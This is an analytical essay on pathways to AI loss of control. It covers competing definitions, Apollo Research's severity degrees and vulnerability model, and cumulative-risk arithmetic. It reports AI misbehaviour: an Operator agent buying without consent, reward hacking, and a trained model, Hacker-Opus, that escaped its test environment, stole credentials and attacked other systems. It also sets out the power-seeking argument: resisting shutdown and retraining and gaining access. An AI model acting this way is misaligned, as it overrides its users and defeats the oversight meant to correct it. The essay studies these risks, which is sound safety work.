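# Pathways to AI Loss of Control: Capabilities, Access and Triggers

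## What loss of control means and what leads to it

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this concern decades before anyone had built a machine that could escape human control. It has become a practical question because companies now sell agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. An agent must be able to act on the world to be useful, and the same ability allows it to act wrongly.

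Lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels have started using the term "loss of control" without settling what it covers. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public sources, called it "poorly defined to date". The broadest definition technically includes a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails, while other writers reserve the term for human extinction.

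### Two definitions

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control broadly, as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses a narrower definition. In its scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

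The Commission's and the Safety Report's definitions differ on a small incident from 2025. A user told Operator, an agent made by OpenAI, to find the cheapest option for a purchase. The agent bought it, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before doing anything irreversible. Read literally, the Commission's definition covers this, because the system did something other than what the user asked and so the user could not reliably direct it. The Safety Report's definition doesn't, because someone could have stopped the agent at any point and control was easy to regain.

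The Commission probably did not mean to regulate stray purchases, because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which by its criteria must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, bases its narrower reading of the Code partly on those criteria. The argument seems right, but the Code's definition still differs from the Safety Report's. An unreliable system could do damage across a continent and still obey the first shutdown command. That would be serious enough to meet the Commission's criteria, but it would fall outside the Safety Report's definition because the system would be too easy to stop.

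The Safety Report's definition of loss of control has changed. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether cases where recovery was very hard but possible counted. The 2026 edition's wording, "extremely costly", includes those cases, though its glossary still uses the older phrase.

Other definitions have a different emphasis. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous system, with "potentially catastrophic" consequences. They also urge governments to agree on a shared definition. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, focuses on the operator and defines loss of control as the point at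 which a model has strayed so far from its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the result.

Some researchers classify cases of loss of control by how they come about. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases from accidental ones, and counts long overdependence on AI as accidental, along with systems that interact too fast for anyone to step in. This distinction is practical, because an accident calls for something like a circuit breaker, while an adversary calls for a response that can escalate. Neither distinction specifies how severe an event must be to count as loss of control.

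### Three degrees

Apollo Research tried to fix that by looking at the scenarios writers describe as loss of control. The researchers reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept the passages that explain in causal detail how an AI system brings about an outcome, then compared these with four official definitions, including the Commission's and the Safety Report's. Forty scenarios fitted at least one definition. Of these, the researchers kept the twelve that were concrete enough for them to estimate a monetary cost, either from an existing estimate for a similar disaster or by a rough calculation of their own.

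They judged these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and arrived at three degrees:

- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The Operator purchase belongs here.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
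- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, human extinction being the main case.

Of the twelve scenarios, eight were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation. The researchers concluded that "loss of control" in the literature doesn't really refer to Deviation.

The line between Deviation and Bounded comes from the US Department of Homeland Security. In 2011 the department treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, which is about $1.4 billion after inflation. To place that on a scale from 0 to 100, the researchers used logarithms, with $1 at the bottom and $550 trillion, roughly their price for human extinction, at the top:

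score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(550 trillion)

For the threshold this gives 100 × 9.15 / 14.74, or about 62. Each further point stands for about 40 per cent more money. Here is how some of the scenarios come out under the same formula:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
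| An email assistant makes Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems black out power grids in the US and EU | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| A security system locks out its administrators, and hospitals and ports seize up | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a lethal engineered virus | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Humanity dies out | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

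The estimates are rough. For the security system, the researchers scaled up the local damage from two hurricanes to the whole United States, which gave a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. The logarithmic scale makes this uncertainty look small, since a twentyfold range takes up only nine points. It also means that changing the cost assigned to extinction, which anchors the scale, has little effect on the scores. If that cost were ten times as high, the $1.4 billion line would drop only from 62 to 58.

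The choice of threshold matters more. The same department set its threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at $100 million. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power network would exceed that threshold but still count as only a Deviation on Apollo's scale. None of the twelve scenarios falls between the two thresholds, but a real incident easily could.

A deeper weakness is that Apollo Research used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on the graph's diagonal. It did this because the literature seldom gives enough detail to estimate persistence separately. But the two can diverge. A blackout may be enormous and over in a week, while a self-copying program may do little harm for years and resist every attempt to remove it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises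 Bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence, a combination Apollo's method cannot produce. Apollo calls the taxonomy approximate and lists cases in which severity and persistence diverge as a subject for further work.

There is also reason to doubt that small events fall outside loss of control just because no scenarios describe them. People write scenarios to warn of disasters that haven't happened, so they don't need to imagine an agent making an unwanted purchase. The money filter also favours extinction scenarios, because extinction is easy to price. All four Strict scenarios use the same figure, an average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000. The three degrees are useful terms, but twelve passages can't show where loss of control begins.

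IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a rival scale with six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there are "limited containment options". Because some containment is still possible, level 5 includes events that Apollo would call Bounded.

### Capability, access and trigger

Loss of control depends on an AI system's capability, access and propensity. Its *capability* is what it can do when someone prompts it well and gives it the resources it needs. An agent that a company has set up to summarise an employee's email each morning may be capable of forging an invoice, but that hardly matters while it can only display a summary on a screen. Its *propensity* is what it tends to do in realistic use, such as whether it summarises faithfully or invents a meeting when there are few emails. Testers measure capability by trying to get the best performance they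 can, but they need something close to ordinary working conditions to measure propensity. A model that recognises the test can make either result unreliable.

Now the company lets the agent answer mail. For this it needs an *affordance*, a resource or opportunity in its surroundings through which it can act; here that is a connection to the mail server. It also needs a *permission*, an authorisation to take a certain kind of action, in this case to send messages without asking. Either can exist without the other. With the connection alone, the agent drafts replies and waits for approval. With the permission alone, it can't send anything. Resources, affordances and permissions together make up the agent's *access*. (Bengio and colleagues use the word more narrowly and list permissions separately.)

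The risks of combining permissions are easy to overlook. If the agent can also open the employee's files, it can attach any of them to a message, so the company has unintentionally created a way for documents to leak. Apollo Research considers a nearly identical case and proposes confining the agent to one folder that only the user can fill, or having the user approve each message. It would also remove internet access, which the agent doesn't need to answer mail, and permission to delete, since archiving also clears an inbox and the user can undo it. An agent able to open cloud accounts could even start other agents. If these ran autonomously without human knowledge or permission, they would be a *rogue deployment*.

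In the Operator purchase, the agent in one sense lacked permission, because OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying. But it could reach the checkout, and nothing there stopped it. If a limit on an agent's permissions exists only as an instruction or a trained habit, it is only as reliable as the agent's propensity to follow it. A payment system that refuses any transfer without a code from a human enforces the limit whatever the agent's propensities, at least until the agent finds a way around the system or persuades someone to enter the code.

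This becomes pressing when the company gives the office agent its next job, paying invoices. How much it matters depends on the *deployment context*, meaning the task people use a system for and the setting in which they use it. Paying for a small firm's stationery and paying a hospital's suppliers are different contexts, even if the software is identical. The task matters as well as the setting, so using an AI system to transcribe old documents for an army is different from using one to help the same army choose targets. Apollo Research calls a context high-stakes when a failure would do severe harm, and when complexity and short reaction times make it likely that one failure sets off others.

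Capability and access only make loss of control possible. The *catalyst*, or trigger, is the failure that causes it, and in Apollo's model it takes one of two forms. One is *misalignment*, in which a system's goals, and so its behaviour, differ from what its developers or users intended. Suppose the company scores the office agent by how few unpaid invoices remain at the end of the day, and the agent learns to pay every invoice on arrival, including forged ones. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It would be more worrying if the agent then hid the payments from the accounts department to protect its score.

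In a *pure malfunction*, the system fails to work as intended although it has no conflicting goal. For example, when users asked older OpenAI models about one very rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute". An office agent could likewise misplace a decimal point and pay a supplier a thousand times too much without having a goal of its own.

Bengio and colleagues also name three conditions: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. The first and third closely match Apollo's model. The second is narrower than Apollo's catalyst because it requires a tendency to use capabilities in ways that undermine control. They would classify the misplaced decimal point as a reliability problem, however large the sum. On Apollo's account, even a perfectly aligned system would pose some risk if it could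 break. Neither model specifies how much capability is enough, since experts don't agree on which abilities loss of control would require, or at what level. Apollo concentrates on access mainly because companies can restrict it before those questions are settled.

Among triggers, a malfunction usually comes last, after capability and access, but misalignment can come first. The office agent may have had its skewed goal since training, without causing harm while it could only write summaries. The last condition is then met when a person gives it permission to make payments. Apollo uses *state of vulnerability* for the condition in which a system has, or could get, enough capability and access for a catalyst to cause loss of control. Loss of control is *suspended* when it will happen later but has not happened yet, perhaps because safeguards are holding.

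## The state-of-vulnerability model

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) considers in its third and last chapter what happens if AI systems keep improving and people keep giving them more to do. It concludes that society will probably reach a state of vulnerability, and from there will probably lose control of an AI system sooner or later. Loss of control here means only the two worse degrees, Bounded and Strict. The argument is theoretical and presents no new data, so the conclusion depends entirely on the reasoning.

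### Two ways to become vulnerable

Stix and colleagues expect the access limits Apollo recommends to weaken over time, partly because capabilities will keep rising, including those that would help a system escape control. They also speculate that a sufficiently advanced system might get around its constraints or find routes to harm that people had thought improbable.

They also expect the incentives to grant access to grow. Restricting an agent's access prevents some harm but also some useful work, and that work becomes more valuable as the agent improves. For example, an electricity company might use an agent for advice on balancing its network. While the agent is mediocre, the company loses little by not letting it control the network. Once the agent does the job better than the staff, withholding control costs the company money every hour, and a rival that grants it can charge less. Governments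 have a similar incentive when they think the first country to use AI in some military role will gain a lasting advantage.

Vulnerability can arise in two ways. On the *human-led* route, people hand over the access themselves. They may misjudge the system, knowingly accept more risk for a more useful system, or feel they have to keep up with competitors. On the *AI-led* route, a system gains access that nobody meant to give it, perhaps by exploiting a security flaw to get more computing resources. The two routes can also combine, as Apollo Research notes in its summary of the Playbook. The electricity company might let its agent read data from the control network, and the agent might then find a way to send commands over the same connection.

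Some evidence suggests that access is easier to extend than to withdraw. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading AI company governs the coding agents it runs internally. The documents named someone who could widen a deployment before an audit, but nobody who could narrow one. A company may well have someone with that authority without saying so, but if it doesn't, access will tend to grow.

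Still, the electricity company also has good reason to avoid blackouts. Stix and colleagues assume that the pressure to grant access will eventually outweigh such caution. That is plausible for a company that would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, but they don't try to show how strong the pressure or the caution is.

### The trigger and the branches

Stix and colleagues compare a vulnerable society to someone sitting on a powder keg, with capability and access as the powder and the catalyst as the spark. They class misalignment as a kind of malfunction. This lets them reconcile the EU's Code of Practice, which traces loss of control to misalignment, with the *International AI Safety Report*, which lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctions. They treat misuse as one way a malfunction can come about, not as a separate kind of catalyst. They think loss of control is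 implausible without a malfunction, although researchers who study gradual loss of control dispute this.

From a state of vulnerability, the model branches:

- **Never.** No catalyst ever occurs, so society keeps control for as long as the system is in service.
- **Immediately.** A catalyst occurs and people lose control.
- **Suspended.** People will lose control later but have not lost it yet.

Loss of control could be suspended because a system is still gathering resources, or because safeguards are containing it. In either case, people may not know that it is suspended, or what is keeping them safe. If the electricity company's agent runs for a year without incident, people cannot tell from that record whether the agent is sound, a safeguard is holding it back, or the conditions that would set off a fault have not come up yet.

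A year without an incident also doesn't show that the next one will be safe. The agent's developer might release a new version, or the company might connect the agent to a second region or stop requiring an engineer to confirm each switching operation. Each change would alter the agent's capability, access or deployment context, and a safeguard that worked before may no longer work. Stix and colleagues say we should then assume that society is back at the first fork. They write that every deployment is a gamble unless someone can guarantee that a catalyst has zero probability.

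The idea of a replay matches one of the hazards Carlucci and colleagues list, a state in which safeguards no longer match the model's capabilities or autonomy. A company can enter that state just by updating an agent without updating its safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues also argue that safeguards can gradually weaken through ordinary variation in how people work, without any single failure. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless changes may read the next one less carefully. If so, the risk can rise even when nobody has changed the system or its setting on purpose, and a company that reassesses its agent only after an update will miss the increase.

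### Why solving alignment would not be enough

Researchers are trying several approaches to alignment, including training models on written principles and using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. Stix and colleagues think it's unclear whether any of these will be enough. But their argument doesn't depend on these approaches failing because, they say, pure malfunctions would remain even if researchers solved alignment completely.

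To stay in the first branch, a perfectly aligned system would also have to avoid every relevant malfunction throughout its service life. Stix and colleagues think this is unlikely, because people often don't learn that a malfunction is possible until it happens. For the same reason, they think it would be extraordinarily difficult to show in advance that a system will never malfunction. Apollo Research calls this "a standard that no complex technology has yet met".

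That claim is hard to dispute for malfunctions in general. But most malfunctions do little harm, and the model requires one that leads to Bounded or Strict loss of control. Whether a pure malfunction could do this depends a lot on how society became vulnerable.

On the AI-led route, the electricity company's agent starts without access to the switches. It would have to break into the control network, avoid detection and keep its access while engineers tried to remove it. A misaligned agent might have a reason to do all this, but an agent that had merely misread a sensor would not, and random errors are very unlikely to add up to a successful break-in. A fault could conceivably corrupt the agent's goals, but the catalyst would then be misalignment. On the human-led route, the company has already given the agent control of the switches, so one misread sensor could lead it to cut off a city's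 power.

So solving alignment would probably remove most of the danger on the AI-led route but leave much of it on the human-led route. Stix and colleagues don't draw this distinction. Given the distinction, their conclusion that alignment alone isn't enough still holds, but more narrowly, for systems that people have put in charge of things that can fail badly and fast. The distinction also suggests limiting how much control any one system has, a remedy that doesn't require anyone to rule out malfunctions.

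Researchers have looked less closely at this half of the model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a judgement of the evidence's quality, not a probability. It considered only systems that seek power and left out those that are unpredictable without pursuing a goal. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), which traces possible routes to loss of control when companies use AI to develop AI, also assumes a system that is misaligned and hides it. Neither shows how often a malfunction alone would be enough to cause loss of control.

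### Does "eventually" follow?

Stix and colleagues find it "highly unlikely" that a society on this path would never face a threat of loss of control. They also say that most pathways from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to such a threat. The number of pathways can't by itself show that the threat is likely, because the pathways may not be equally likely, just as a coin is far less likely to land on its edge than on heads or tails. The overall risk depends on how likely each branch is and how the risk adds up when society faces it repeatedly.

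Suppose there is some chance of losing control in each year, provided it hasn't happened already. Call these chances p1, p2 and so on. To find the chance of having lost control at some point in the first n years, multiply together the chances of getting through each year, then subtract the result from 1:

total = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

If the yearly chance stays at 1 per cent, the total chance after ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent. After 100 years it is 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards 100. But the yearly chance may change. The table shows what happens in four cases that start at 1 per cent.

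| Yearly chance | Total after 5 years | After 10 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| Doubles each year | 28% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Halves each year | 1.9% | 1.98% | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| Falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of 1%, and so on | 2.3% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 100% |

If the yearly chance doubles each year, the total chance is 28 per cent after five years and 82 per cent after seven, and the yearly chance reaches its ceiling of 100 per cent in the eighth. If the yearly chance halves each year, the total levels off just under 2 per cent.

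Eubanks (2008) offers a helpful way to think about the halving case in *Survival Strategies*, a paper on how anything from computer files to a civilisation could last indefinitely. He converts an endless run of shrinking risks into "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level that would be equally dangerous. A risk that halves each year is equivalent to two years at risk, and one that falls by 40 per cent a year is equivalent to two and a half. A society could therefore face some risk every year forever and be in no more danger overall than if it faced the first year's risk for a few years and then none.

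If the years are independent and no single year is certain to bring failure, then eventual failure is certain if and only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. A constant chance of 1 per cent a year does, but a chance that starts at 1 per cent and halves each year adds up to only 2 per cent. Failure can still be certain when the risk falls towards zero, as in the table's last row, where the yearly chance shrinks so slowly that the sum grows without limit. In that case, though, the cumulative chance of failure would take about 10^30 years to reach 50 per cent, which is too long to matter in practice.

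In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) reach the same condition in continuous time for catastrophes that would end or permanently ruin civilisation. The chance of survival is e to the power of minus the total risk over the whole future. It is above zero only if that total is finite, which roughly means that the world must eventually keep getting safer.

This partly supports Stix and colleagues, because if the risk settles at any fixed level above zero, society will eventually lose control. Anyone who rejects their conclusion needs a reason to expect the risk to fall fast enough. But Stix and colleagues also need a reason to expect that it won't, and the impossibility of proving that the risk is zero isn't one. In the halving case, the risk is never zero and nobody could certify any year as safe, yet the chance that society never loses control is about 98 per cent.

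If society does become vulnerable, Stix and colleagues' main remedy is to hold loss of control in "perennial" suspension with several layers of safeguards, from testing and monitoring to emergency plans. By the same arithmetic, safeguards that only keep the yearly risk constant can't do this, because the risk accumulates until loss of control is nearly certain. For suspension to last, the safeguards have to keep improving relative to the systems they contain. Stix and colleagues do say that safeguards should adapt as better ones become available, but they present this as a caveat even though their remedy can't work without it.

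### Whether the rolls are independent

Multiplying the yearly chances together is straightforward if each year's risk is independent, but some of our uncertainty carries over from year to year. Suppose there is an even chance that a system has a hidden flaw, that such a flaw would cause loss of control with a 10 per cent chance each year, and that nothing else can go wrong. The risk in the first year is then 5 per cent. If every year carried an independent 5 per cent risk, the total after 100 years would be over 99 per cent. In this example, the total can never exceed 50 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the system has no flaw.

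Whether the world turns out safe or unsafe seems to depend at least partly on an unchanging fact about AI systems. If it does, facing the same situation again doesn't give society a new chance to fail. A new version of a system may bring new flaws, and therefore some new risk. But Stix and colleagues treat every change as an entirely new chance of failure, which is probably too pessimistic when the new version has much in common with one that has run safely for years.

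Dependence between systems can also increase the risk. The threat map describes a misaligned system that helps develop its successors and passes its misalignment on to them. Replacing the system with a newer version wouldn't help, because the newer version would be misaligned too.

Safeguards raise a similar problem. Eubanks imagines a file on a hard drive that has a 50 per cent chance of failing each year. The owner adds one more copy every year and replaces any drive that fails. The file has about a 29 per cent chance of surviving forever, because it becomes less and less likely that all the drives will fail in the same year. But this works only if the drives fail independently. If there is a constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys all the drives at once, the owner is certain to lose the file eventually.

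Adding safeguards helps less when they share a weakness. Suppose an electricity company has a monitoring system and a set of hard limits on switching, and each misses 1 in 100 dangerous commands. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 in 10,000 dangerous commands will get past both. But if a shared weakness makes both miss the same 1 in 200, a third safeguard with that weakness will miss those commands too. The safeguards could easily share a weakness if the company uses the same AI model to run the network and to monitor it.

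### Risk per month and risk per change

The yearly figures also combine danger that builds up over time with danger that comes with each change. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models both for an AI company approaching systems that outperform top human experts. *State risk* accumulates every month that a system of a given capability is in use. *Step risk* comes with each gain in capability, however fast the company makes it. If the company slows down, it spends longer at each level, so the state risk goes up and the step risk stays the same. Slower progress also leaves more time for safety research, which lowers both risks.

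Stix and colleagues' replay mostly concerns change, including changes in access and setting, so it resembles step risk. A pure malfunction in a system that stays the same is more like state risk. The balance between the two affects Apollo's advice to delay or avoid entering a state of vulnerability. Before society becomes vulnerable, waiting helps with both kinds of risk. Afterwards, a company that stops updating its systems avoids the risk from further updates, but a dangerous system remains dangerous every month it stays in service.

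The danger in Gan's model ends when the company reaches its goal, which takes 18 months at full speed, so the total risk stays below 100 per cent. In the main scenario it is 75 per cent, and shifting computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts it to 51 per cent. If the total risk starts at 25 per cent, a similar shift cuts it to 14 per cent. These figures follow from judgements that Gan feeds into the model and are not forecasts, but they show that a risk can be very high without being certain and that safety work can reduce it substantially. It remains an open question whether the danger really would end. Gan assumes that it would, just as Stix and colleagues assume that it would continue.

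The strongest case for Stix and colleagues' conclusion rests on the number of AI systems society will use, not on an infinite future. Each system may be in service for only a few years, but there will be many of them. If one system has a 1 per cent chance of causing loss of control each year, its chance over three years is about 3 per cent. With 100 such systems and independent risks, the chance that at least one causes loss of control is about 95 per cent, which is close enough to certainty for practical purposes. If the yearly chance for each system is 1 in 100,000, however, the total is only about 0.3 per cent. Both yearly chances are above zero, and the Playbook doesn't establish which is closer to the truth.

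### What the authors decline to estimate

Stix and colleagues say they do not quantify the risk or assess how likely any particular scenario is. They also leave open what level of capability is required and when society would enter a state of vulnerability. They list several of these questions for future research, along with which sequences of events are most likely to lead to loss of control.

Carlucci and colleagues considered the usual method of estimating risk, which breaks a threat into steps and gives each a probability, and found that it fails at every stage for loss of control. Researchers have no established way to divide the path into steps, no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and no mature tests of propensity. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) identifies another obstacle: people can fully observe loss of control only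 after it has happened.

But "highly unlikely" is also an estimate, even without a number. It requires a view on whether the risk will rise or fall over time, and the Playbook gives reasons for both. Growing capability and access raise the risk, while testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do lower it. Stix and colleagues don't weigh these against each other, so they can't say which row of the table applies.

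Apollo's shorter summary of the Playbook states the claim more carefully: in the unsafe world, loss of control would eventually occur "unless specific countermeasures are successful". This version is much easier to defend because it predicts loss of control only if safeguards fail to keep up, and leaves open how likely that is.

### What the definition already assumes

The claim that a vulnerable society loses control when it meets a catalyst is true by the definition of vulnerability. The more important question, and a much harder one, is whether any actual system has made society vulnerable.

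Suppose the electricity company's agent can open every switch on the network, but engineers can restore power by hand within an hour. A fault would be a nuisance but not Bounded loss of control, so on a strict reading the company isn't vulnerable. Now suppose the engineers haven't practised for five years. Perhaps they could still restore power that quickly, but nobody will know for sure until the agent fails. Whether the company is vulnerable depends on whether they can, and the definition gives no way to find out.

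The model has a deeper problem with safeguards. Stix and colleagues say that loss of control may be suspended because safeguards are containing a system. But if those safeguards would hold when a catalyst occurred, the catalyst wouldn't be enough to cause loss of control, so society wouldn't have been vulnerable. Their branches also leave out the possibility that a catalyst occurs, the safeguards catch it, and they keep catching such failures until the system is retired. This fits neither the "never" branch, which requires that no catalyst occurs, nor the "suspended" branch, in which loss of control is still to come. Yet it is the outcome Stix and colleagues want society to aim for when they recommend perennial suspension.

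Safety engineers define hazards much as this model defines vulnerability. In the method that Carlucci and colleagues use, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with the worst conditions in the system's surroundings. Engineers use this definition to decide which states a system must stay out of, not to predict that the worst conditions will occur, and they turn each hazard into a rule against entering that state. The concept of vulnerability could serve the same purpose for AI. The electricity company doesn't need to guess which fault its agent will have before deciding that no single fault should be able to black out a region.

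This reply shows that the concept can still guide design, but a rule about which states to avoid can't support a prediction that society will come to harm in one of them.

The problem with safeguards could be fixed fairly simply by calling a society vulnerable if a catalyst would cause loss of control *once the safeguards had failed*. Loss of control would then require both a catalyst and a failure of the safeguards, and the risk would be the product of the two probabilities. If a catalyst has a 10 per cent chance of occurring in a given year, and the safeguards have a 5 per cent chance of failing to contain it, the risk for that year is 0.5 per cent. The model would be less dramatic, but it would include the case in which safeguards work.

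### From "cannot be proved safe" to "assume unsafe"

Stix and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a system free of malfunctions, and then apply the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. They say we should therefore "reasonably assume" that a state of vulnerability does eventually lead to loss of control. From there on, they treat this cautious assumption as a prediction, describing the unsafe world as one where a catalyst *will* set off the bomb and concluding that it is implausible for society never to face a loss of control.

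An assumption can be justified as a precaution without being true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from toxicology, where regulators usually set a limit for people by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100. This leaves a margin of safety and doesn't mean that people are 100 times as sensitive as the animals. Regulators act on such defaults until they know more, and the encyclopedia warns against confusing them with judgements about what a substance is actually like.

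Some philosophers think that precaution should shape beliefs. *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* rejects the principle as a decision rule in medicine but defends it as a guide to what doctors and other decision makers should believe. On this view, a regulator might be right to believe that a system is dangerous on fairly weak evidence, because a mistaken belief in its safety would be so harmful. Critics object that forming beliefs this way distorts our picture of the world over time. Even if the approach is right for regulators, it would be a poor basis for a theoretical model of how likely loss of control is.

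The best defence of Stix and colleagues is that they mainly want to guide action. At the end of the chapter they suggest that society act as if loss of control *could* happen but has not happened yet. This requires much less than believing that it will happen. The case for acting this way is strong because the worst outcomes are irreversible, and by the time there is proof of danger it could be too late to respond.

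There is also a case for making developers show that their systems are safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows an argument from a judge's dissent in a dispute over nuclear tests, that the party that may be creating an irreversible danger often holds most of the information about it. AI developers are in that position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a developer required to demonstrate safety also has a reason to investigate, whereas one that can sell its product until someone else proves harm may prefer not to know.

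But the encyclopedia says that shifting the burden of proof would require developers to show safety only up to some threshold. It calls the idea that they would have to prove safety with certainty a common misconception. For example, a regulator could require good evidence that the yearly chance of a severe failure is below one in a million and that the operator can shut the system down when it fails. The only threshold Stix and colleagues discuss is zero, which no developer could meet. But they don't apply that standard to every deployment. They would rule out AI in a few settings whatever the benefits, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. Elsewhere they ask people to weigh the benefits of greater access against the risks, which requires some view of how much risk is acceptable, even without a specific number.

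## The argument that misaligned AI would seek power

The danger on the AI-led route to vulnerability comes mostly from misaligned systems with a reason to seek more access than people gave them. Many researchers think almost any wrong goal would give a system such a reason.

### How a system ends up with the wrong goal

Developers can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they reward a system for something easier to measure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique of the argument, gives the example of an agent rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants.

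An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it learned key collection as a goal in itself. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. During training, collecting keys had led to opening chests, so the agent earned reward whichever goal it pursued.

Reward hacking may also cause misalignment, if a system that learns to cheat on its training tasks becomes willing to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic researchers reported this in 2025 for models trained on the company's own tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result at the UK's AI Security Institute with four openly available models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

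The researchers trained the models on programming problems and left three loopholes through which a model could earn the reward by cheating. In some runs they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In others they did not mention the loopholes in the prompt, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described them. For comparison, they repeated the training with the loopholes closed. Afterwards they tested the models for unrelated misbehaviour, such as framing a colleague.

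All four models learned to cheat in most of the runs where the prompt asked them not to. Both Olmo models learned to cheat with the invented documents alone, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The Olmo models then misbehaved in 5.7 to 12.8 per cent of the tests overall, mostly because of the colleague test, where the rate was 15 to 65 per cent.

Cheating can spread into wider misbehaviour, but it doesn't do so reliably. The smaller Olmo model also misbehaved more when the loopholes were closed, so its misbehaviour is harder to attribute to cheating. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before they had cheated. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but became less misaligned.

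An experiment at Anthropic produced more serious misbehaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its closed test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version they started from never made an unauthorised attack. Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests without an obvious grader, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation.

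### Why power would be useful

Hacker-Opus stole credentials because they helped it get a better score. The power-seeking argument generalises from cases like this. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and information, and keeping one's final goal unchanged, help with a very wide range of final goals (Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*.

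The office agent described earlier learned to leave as few unpaid invoices as possible. If it could plan well enough, it would have reason to stop the accounts department from switching it off, to get a higher payment limit, and to avoid retraining that might make it care about forgeries. It would have these reasons even if it didn't dislike people or fear death.

Several researchers have tried to prove a version of this mathematically. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. The power of a state *s* is

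power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself. The definition subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over the different reward functions the agent might have.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states, any of which it can stay in forever. If it cares enough about the long run, it will go to whichever of these four end states has the highest reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible arrangements of the four rewards, so in the other three quarters the agent does best by avoiding it. Turner and colleagues prove a general version: if the possibilities one option leads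 to include a relabelled copy of those another leads to, at least as many arrangements favour the first option as the second.

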